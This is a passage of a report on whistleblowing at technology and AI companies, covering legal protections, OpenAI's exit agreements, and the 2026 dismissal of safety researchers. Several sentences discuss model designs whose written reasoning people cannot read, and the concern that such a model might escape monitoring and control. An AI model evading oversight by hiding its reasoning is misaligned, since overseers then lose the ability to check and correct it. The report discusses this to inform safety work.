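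Twitter replied that it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and that his account was full of inaccuracies. The Senate held a hearing. Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying the company, added the allegations to his court case but completed the purchase in October 2022 before any trial.

No penalty based on Zatko's disclosures is publicly known, and no court has decided whether they were accurate. The FTC had fined Twitter $150 million in May 2022, before he reported, for using phone numbers collected for security to target advertising. In November 2023 a judge refused to release the company, by then called X, from the FTC's order. The order made it easier for the FTC to act than for the SEC, because the FTC needed to show only that the company had breached existing commitments. But a regulator with the power to act may still decide not to, or may act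 without telling the public.

Zatko had some financial protection before he went to the authorities. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Twitter agreed in June 2022 to pay him about $7 million, mostly for lost pay. The settlement restricted what he could say in public but allowed him to speak to Congress and government agencies. He later worked for the US government.

### WhatsApp: four versions of one complaint

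Attaullah Baig's case shows how hard it is to fit a security warning into a law about investors. Baig became head of security at Meta's WhatsApp in 2021. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, he alleges that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that attackers took over about 100,000 accounts a day. He believed this violated an FTC order under which Facebook had paid $5 billion and promised stronger privacy protection.

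Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* reports that Baig complained to the SEC in November 2024 and wrote to Zuckerberg the next month. Meta dismissed him in February 2025, citing poor performance. It denies retaliating and has called his claims distorted.

In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed the first version of Baig's lawsuit but let him try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) explains that Baig had not adequately alleged that he reported breaches of the SEC's rules on disclosing cybersecurity problems, or facts amounting to securities or wire fraud. Kim (2026), in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*, adds that the judge saw no connection between his reports and Meta's internal accounting controls, which the SEC also regulates. Sarbanes-Oxley would not have protected him for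 reporting only a breach of the FTC order, however many users the breach exposed.

Baig rewrote the complaint, and in September the judge let part of it go ahead because it now plausibly alleged that he had reported violations of SEC rules (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). Meta then argued that the managers responsible had not known about any protected report, much the same defence that had defeated the executive who complained about "real time" advertising. On 27 November the judge rejected this defence for now. Meta and three executives must face the claim because the fourth version of the complaint plausibly alleges that they knew of or suspected such a report (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*).

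No court has yet considered whether Baig's security claims are true or why Meta dismissed him. It took more than 21 months after his dismissal just to establish that the case can continue. A wealthy former executive can perhaps wait that long, but for most employees the delay would be a reason to settle or give up.

### Meta's order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed a severance agreement after the company dismissed her in 2017. She promised not to criticise the company or its staff (a non-disparagement clause) and agreed to take disputes to private arbitration. Meta says she accepted $780,000 in return, according to *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026).

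In her June 2026 lawsuit, *Sarah Wynn-Williams v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Wynn-Williams (2026) alleges that she signed under duress because she needed health insurance and repayment of more than $300,000 in business expenses, which she says she never received. She later reported what she had seen, including Meta's dealings with China, to the SEC, the Justice Department and Congress. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*.

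Meta went to an emergency arbitrator as the book was coming out. The arbitrator could not stop the publisher, because it had not signed the agreement, but barred Wynn-Williams from promoting the book or disparaging Meta. She says the arbitrator did not hear her before making the order. She faces a $50,000 fine if she breaches it, according to CzechCrunch's *Šířila Facebook po světě, pak popsala temnou stránku Zuckerberga*. In May 2026 she sat on stage in silence at the Hay literary festival, and the audience gave her a standing ovation.

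Meta says that it dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, that an investigation found her harassment allegations misleading and unfounded, and that the book contains false accusations. It wants the arbitration to continue to its conclusion. On 4 September 2026, a federal judge ruled that she had waited too long to challenge the order in court, because she had participated fully in the arbitration for over a year (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). The ruling leaves the order in force but does not settle whether her claims about Meta are true.

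Wynn-Williams's case shows that the laws that protect a report to officials do not generally protect a book about the same facts. An SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency, and she testified to a Senate committee in April 2025 despite the order. Meta has a fair point that she took money in exchange for a promise, but the public had no part in that agreement and may lose information it needs. The attempt to silence her also helped make the book a bestseller, so it may have done Meta more harm than good.

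### What separated the cases

| Case | Legal hook | What the recipient could do | Evidence | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Accuracy standards for laboratories | Inspect the laboratory and stop testing | First-hand accounts, then the laboratory's records | Legal threats; over $400,000 in fees for one family |
| Facebook (Haugen) | Deceiving investors, then consumers | SEC: investigate and seek fines. States: demand documents and sue | Tens of thousands of internal pages | Public attacks, but no lawsuit |
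| Twitter (Zatko) | Deceiving investors; breach of an FTC order | Investigate and seek fines | Own account, with internal documents | Dismissal; about $7 million in settlement |
| WhatsApp (Baig) | Deceiving investors; SEC rules | SEC: investigate. Court: compensate him | Own reports and letters to management | Dismissal; unfinished lawsuit |
| Meta (Wynn-Williams) | Reports to officials protected; memoir mostly not | Congress: hold hearings. SEC: investigate | Own account and correspondence | Gagging order and threat of fines |

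In these cases, the regulator's ability to act seems to have mattered more than the law against retaliation. Theranos is the only case in which a report clearly led to the harm ending quickly, and neither whistleblower there relied on Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank. CMS could check the complaint against a written standard within weeks. Haugen had the best protection of the five, since she had reported to the SEC, had lawyers and had already left the company. But the known penalties came from states using a different law.

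Legal power was not enough by itself. The FTC already had orders against both Twitter and Facebook, which gave it about as strong a basis for action as a regulator can have. Theranos was also an easier target. Its one central product did not work, and without its laboratory certificates it had almost nothing to sell. Meta could pay billions and keep operating. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of the regulator from the effects of company size, the simplicity of the fault and newspaper coverage, which was heavy in most of them.

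Documents also made a difference, because other people can use them without the whistleblower's further help. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit by WhatsApp users who alleged that Meta's staff could read their encrypted messages. The users relied on anonymous whistleblowers but gave no facts to show how those people knew, as National Law Review's *ANONYMOUS AND UNSUBSTANTIATED* (2026) explains. They did not have to name their sources, but they did have to show that the sources had first-hand knowledge or some other reliable basis. An insider who wants to stay anonymous therefore needs records that support the allegation without their testimony, but copying those records exposes the insider to a claim of theft.

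Protection can still be important, because it mainly affects who comes forward, while a capable regulator affects what happens next. CMS could not have acted on Cheung's letter if she had been too frightened to send it. The people in the table spoke up despite the risks, and some had unusual resources. Shultz had wealthy parents, and Zatko had a famous name and a settlement. A laboratory technician or engineer without those advantages may have seen the same problems and kept quiet, and no case study would record it.

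Famous cases also make whistleblowing look more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 employees report serious wrongdoing and 100 of the reports lead to action. If journalists cover half of the successful reports and 2% of the others, the public hears about 50 successes and 18 failures. Whistleblowing then appears to work 74% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

For its *Case Studies*, AIWI identified more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies, and has published six about named people and 16 about anonymous ones. It reports that all six named cases had an "impact" on the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an impact, and it would probably not have heard of a case that received none. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side.

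A fairer test would follow every report an agency receives, including those it closes without action. The SEC could do this with its own records. Its 2025 report gives only the number of tips and awards, not how many tips led staff to open an investigation.

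## What happens to people who raise safety concerns inside AI companies?

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, much like the promise Sarah Wynn-Williams had made to Facebook. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, such as shares. Equity "vests" in instalments over several years, and people who leave normally keep whatever has vested. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that permanently barred them from publicly criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign or later broke the terms, they could lose vested equity, in some cases worth millions of dollars. OpenAI seems to have done this since 2017, and for about seven years outsiders could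 not tell whether former employees were quiet because they were content or because they had signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 without signing an agreement not to criticise the company. The next month he wrote on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the equity he had given up by not signing was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He was free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

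On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day Sam Altman wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former staff that it had never done so. It promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and to release people who had already signed, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. More than 500 people may have signed. Only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them, although others may not have mentioned it.

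Altman apologised and said he had not known that OpenAI could take equity back, but Vox reported that he and other senior leaders had approved the provisions. In a court filing described in Futurism's *Former OpenAI Employee Rages Against Sam Altman*, the former researcher Todor Markov wrote that the episode convinced him Altman had lied to staff. Markov had since moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and an executive can approve a contract without reading every clause. OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it seems to have worked. AIWI quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed.

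### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter asked AI companies to:

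- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators
- support open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- not retaliate against people who go public after official channels have failed.

Companies have the most reason to resist the last demand, because it lets the employee decide when the reporting channels have failed. The EU's Whistleblower Directive reduces this problem by setting deadlines for responding to reports. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that April. Google did not comment.

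In July, OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. The agreements appeared to make staff ask permission before taking concerns to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI insisted it had never tried to prevent such reports. Five senators also wrote to Altman. The Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* asked whether the company followed the strict rules against retaliation it imposed on its suppliers. No SEC action on the complaint is publicly known.

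Anthropic's standard severance agreements had similar terms. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. Both companies changed their practice after bad publicity, and no law at the time stopped another developer from offering staff the terms that OpenAI had dropped.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic handle reports

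OpenAI published its internal reporting policy in October 2024 and replaced it in January 2026 with a longer version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Anthropic published a narrower document, which AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reviews.

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services; former staff where EU law requires it | Employees and board members; apparently also research partners and evaluators |
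| Which concerns count | Breaches of law or company policy; any good-faith concern that OpenAI's AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; unpublished policies cover the rest |
| Who examines the report | Compliance, human resources, legal or security staff for misconduct; Compliance and technical experts for AI safety | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or Anthropic's president if the report concerns that officer |
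| Anonymity | A hotline that allows anonymous two-way messages | Anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside company's system |
| Reports to outsiders | Any government authority, without telling OpenAI first; the public only in limited cases under EU law | Secrecy agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing |
| Published results | None promised | None yet; promises monitoring and outside reviews |

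OpenAI's policy covers more people and more subjects, but it treats safety concerns less formally than misconduct. An employee who reports misconduct should normally hear back within 30 days. When an employee reports a safety concern, the Compliance team mainly checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The policy does not classify this check as a formal investigation. Someone who believes a launch is dangerous may therefore learn only that the right executives approved it.

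At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who examine reports work for the company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps run the safety framework and also receives reports that the company has broken it. Transformer criticised OpenAI's earlier policy for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. The 2026 version gives Compliance the main role and allows serious safety concerns to go to a board committee, but staff cannot require this.

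OpenAI's policy also says staff should report misconduct such as unauthorised disclosure to third parties and unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels". One of the teams that may receive reports, Global Security Investigations, also investigates leaks. An employee who tells that team about something they learned in an unapproved chat could be investigated themselves.

As of December 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published either no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one, according to AIWI. Google's general code of conduct promises not to retaliate against employees or contractors who raise concerns, but Future of Life Institute (2025) found that DeepMind had no public policy of its own and had not explained why. The institute also scores developers on whether they make clear that secrecy agreements can't block reports about safety. AIWI reports that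 in the January 2026 edition of these scores, Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each received 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers received 0.

Outsiders cannot tell whether these channels work without figures on how staff use them. Anthropic has informally given METR some information about use, but neither company regularly publishes the number of reports, their outcomes or the rate of retaliation. Even a low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that staff have few concerns or that they don't trust the channel.

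Staff have reasons to be wary of reporting concerns internally. AIWI cites SEC data in which 75% of the people in successful cases in 2021 had reported internally first, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. These figures describe different groups, so they don't show how much more likely internal reporters are to suffer retaliation. If they described the same group, people who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not ((95/75) ÷ (5/25) ≈ 6.3). A higher risk is plausible, since managers can't punish someone for a report they don't know about.

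*Call on AI companies*, a post from AIWI's campaign to get whistleblowing policies published, quotes an insider who felt uncomfortable even asking about the reporting procedure. Another expected that using it would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, and such consequences would be the hardest kind to prove in court. These are only two people, chosen by a group that campaigns on the subject.

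### What insiders have disclosed anonymously

Many insiders go to journalists instead. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists 16 AI safety cases from the year to February 2026, out of 30 anonymous cases it selected. Seven of the 16 concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic.

Some of the disclosures contradicted what a company had implied about its own safety work. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days and had sometimes tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. Either fact would have been hard to learn from a system card. That August, an anonymous Meta employee gave Reuters an internal document that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys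 general wrote to AI companies.

AIWI chose the cases and interpreted "safety" broadly. One case is about slow progress in building data centres, and another concerns legal demands that OpenAI sent to non-profit critics, whose leaders complained under their own names. The list includes no cases at Google, but staff there may have had just as many concerns and been less willing to talk to reporters. AIWI also credits some disclosures with causing events that merely followed them, such as a French police raid on xAI's offices.

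Going to the press anonymously is also becoming riskier. In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and had given it news articles to identify which employees had seen the leaked information. Anonymity would offer the source little protection if only a few people had seen a document.

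A survey could reach people who never report anything. AIWI designed one with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people have, what stops them from raising them and how their companies respond. AIWI had posted no results on the survey's page by June 2026. Employees with a grievance are more likely to take part, so any results will need careful reading. AIWI also has to confirm that respondents really work at these companies without learning who they are. It plans to use trivia that only insiders would know and to look for inconsistent answers. These checks should catch careless impostors but perhaps not former employees.

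### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's investigators.

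Hindustan Times later published a fuller account, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on models' written reasoning, which lets people see some of how a model reaches a decision. They wanted developers to preserve this reasoning. In summer 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer but write down less.

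Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel and helped write a similar proposal in August, which he discussed with a senior executive and a board member. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt was also one of the three outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

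On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. Its security team called in several employees, including the three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

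The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, her access to an executive's email, which she had needed for earlier work and had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and says she reported it immediately.

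OpenAI says the three repeatedly broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It says that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself. In a statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

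OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or what harm followed. The public has not seen the Signal messages, some of which probably no longer exist, or the authorisation that Balesni says he received. As Mowshowitz accepts, OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence. Explaining a leak can disclose the secret again, and accusing former employees in detail risks a defamation claim.

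Both accounts are plausible. OpenAI had suffered a damaging leak, and any investigator would be interested in disappearing messages between staff and the suspected leaker. But OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR's team, and Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI also dismissed three well-known safety advocates at the same hour, for what seem to be different faults, without telling them in writing what they had done.

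Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI had signed a White House accord on outside evaluators two days before the news broke. Koch founded AIWI and wrote the article with two other critics of OpenAI, so it is an argument for one side. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. But OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors in November, although METR's assignment is narrower than the one it had proposed.

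Dismissals can frighten colleagues even when the company had a good reason for them. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. Wang, quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, worries that they will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". If so, the embedded assessors will learn less from interviews than they would have a few months earlier.

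### Would California's law protect them?

No court has examined the dismissals. The following analysis relies on the public accounts and assumes that California law applies to all three.

Korbak's contact with METR is unlikely to have been a protected disclosure. Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 lists outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports, even those the company has invited in. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only because of how he communicated with METR, the dismissal was probably legal under both laws. That explanation alarmed other safety researchers the most, but it would be one of OpenAI's better defences.

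Korbak has also said that talking to METR was his job. Section 1102.5 covers reports that employees make as part of their job, but only if the reports go to a recipient the law lists. His job duties are more relevant to whether he broke company policy, because OpenAI can hardly call his contact with METR unauthorised if it had assigned him to make it. The dispute would then be about the use of Signal and what he wrote there.

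The researchers' internal complaints are a more promising basis for a claim.

| What the researcher did | Did it reach a protected recipient? | Was the subject protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak warned internally that METR would get too little access | Yes, if a manager heard the warning | Doubtful, because no law gave METR a right to access |
| Korbak messaged METR's team | No | Irrelevant without a protected recipient |
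| Balesni took his proposal to a senior executive and a board member | Probably | Only if he reasonably saw a breach of law or a catastrophic danger |
| Wang signed a public letter asking for slower AI development | Doubtful | Doubtful, because it concerned the industry in general |

Designing a model whose reasoning people cannot read is not illegal in itself. Balesni could argue that the design would break a promise in OpenAI's safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding. If he was a covered employee, he could also argue that a model nobody can monitor might escape control and cause a catastrophe. Either argument would need evidence of what he told the executive at the time. A general proposal for the whole industry might not be specific enough.

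If he met that requirement, he would have to show that his report was probably one factor in the dismissal. The timing would help, because OpenAI dismissed him within about two months of the August proposal, inside the 90-day period in which California presumes retaliation. Korbak's internal warnings during the METR investigation probably fall within the same period.

OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. It would have to give a court details it has not made public, including the information it says the researchers mishandled and the rule each of them broke. Its explanation would look weak if employees who had raised no safety concerns used disappearing messages and kept their jobs, but much stronger if it had dismissed others for the same conduct.

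California law would not necessarily protect the researchers from the phone searches. It generally forbids employers to demand access to personal messages, but it makes an exception for those an employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct.

By early December 2026, no lawsuit or official complaint by the three had become public, though private arbitration or a confidential settlement might not be publicly known. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, concerns the Hugging Face attack. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta blames the attack on an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. The state may ask for internal messages to support that allegation, and these could reveal more about how OpenAI treated staff who objected.

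### Other departures

OpenAI had also dismissed a safety executive early in 2026 who had reportedly opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. OpenAI attributed the dismissal to unrelated conduct, which the executive denied. Outsiders have too little evidence to judge who is right.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says he lost his job after taking security concerns to the board. According to Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly what he had done wrong, and that this made the company look worse. Mowshowitz suggests OpenAI may have learned from this to say less the next time.

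Other people left by choice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026, days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack. Coxon warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. The warning spread widely, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed "pacing" AI development. More than a thousand staff at AI companies had called for this in July. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

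A person who resigns no longer has to fear dismissal, and can criticise a company's general direction without revealing secrets. But they lose access to the evidence, and the company loses an internal critic. A claim that a company's culture is broken is also harder for the public to check than a claim that it skipped a particular test.

### Why employees stay quiet

Equity still gives employees a powerful reason to say nothing. OpenAI's 2024 promise protected shares that had already vested, but dismissal normally stops any more from vesting. Most of OpenAI's staff are employed "at will", so the company can dismiss them at any time for any legal reason. Suppose an engineer has $1.2 million in shares due to vest over the next three years and thinks a report carries a 10% risk of dismissal. The expected loss is $120,000 before counting salary, and the engineer gains nothing personally by reporting.

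The risk is greater for someone on a work visa, who might have to leave the country long before a court decided a retaliation lawsuit.

Few companies train frontier models, so a researcher who falls out with one has few similar employers left. But the people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter under their own names have done fairly well. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, where he worked when he signed. Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton run AI research non-profits. However, these people had strong reputations, they signed as a group, and a Harvard law professor represented them for free. Nobody outside the group knows what happened to the six who signed anonymously.

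People who leave an AI company after raising concerns may find work with outside evaluators, but these evaluators depend on the same companies for access. For example, OpenAI could use its right to approve Transluce's staff to keep out someone it had dismissed.

### What companies need to keep secret

AI companies need staff to keep some things confidential. A competitor can copy a new model design from a short description without stealing any files. Companies would also be more reluctant to give evaluators access if staff were free to tell them anything. OpenAI (2026) says that its trade secrets matter to American national security. It forbids current and former employees to reveal them except in disclosures that the law protects.

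A promise to keep a company's secrets is different from a promise not to criticise it. OpenAI's old exit agreement would have stopped former employees from criticising even decisions that OpenAI had announced itself. That restriction protected the company's reputation, not a trade secret. Companies have sometimes invoked secrecy too broadly in politics, too. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, although most such laws protect only reports made in confidence.

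The Astra dispute is harder because the same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety problem. A model's design affects how much of its reasoning people can read. Outsiders need to know the design to fully judge whether monitoring will work, but a competitor who learns it may copy it. Anthropic has at least put its rule for sharing such information in writing. In October it told employees to share information with METR's embedded staff, except for categories such as model architectures, which it considered too likely to leak. The exception may keep METR from learning some things it needs to know, but Anthropic employees can check the rule before they speak.

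The three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Its November agreement with Apollo Research includes one clear rule, that Apollo must involve OpenAI if an unapproved employee gets in touch, but this gives staff no private way to reach Apollo.
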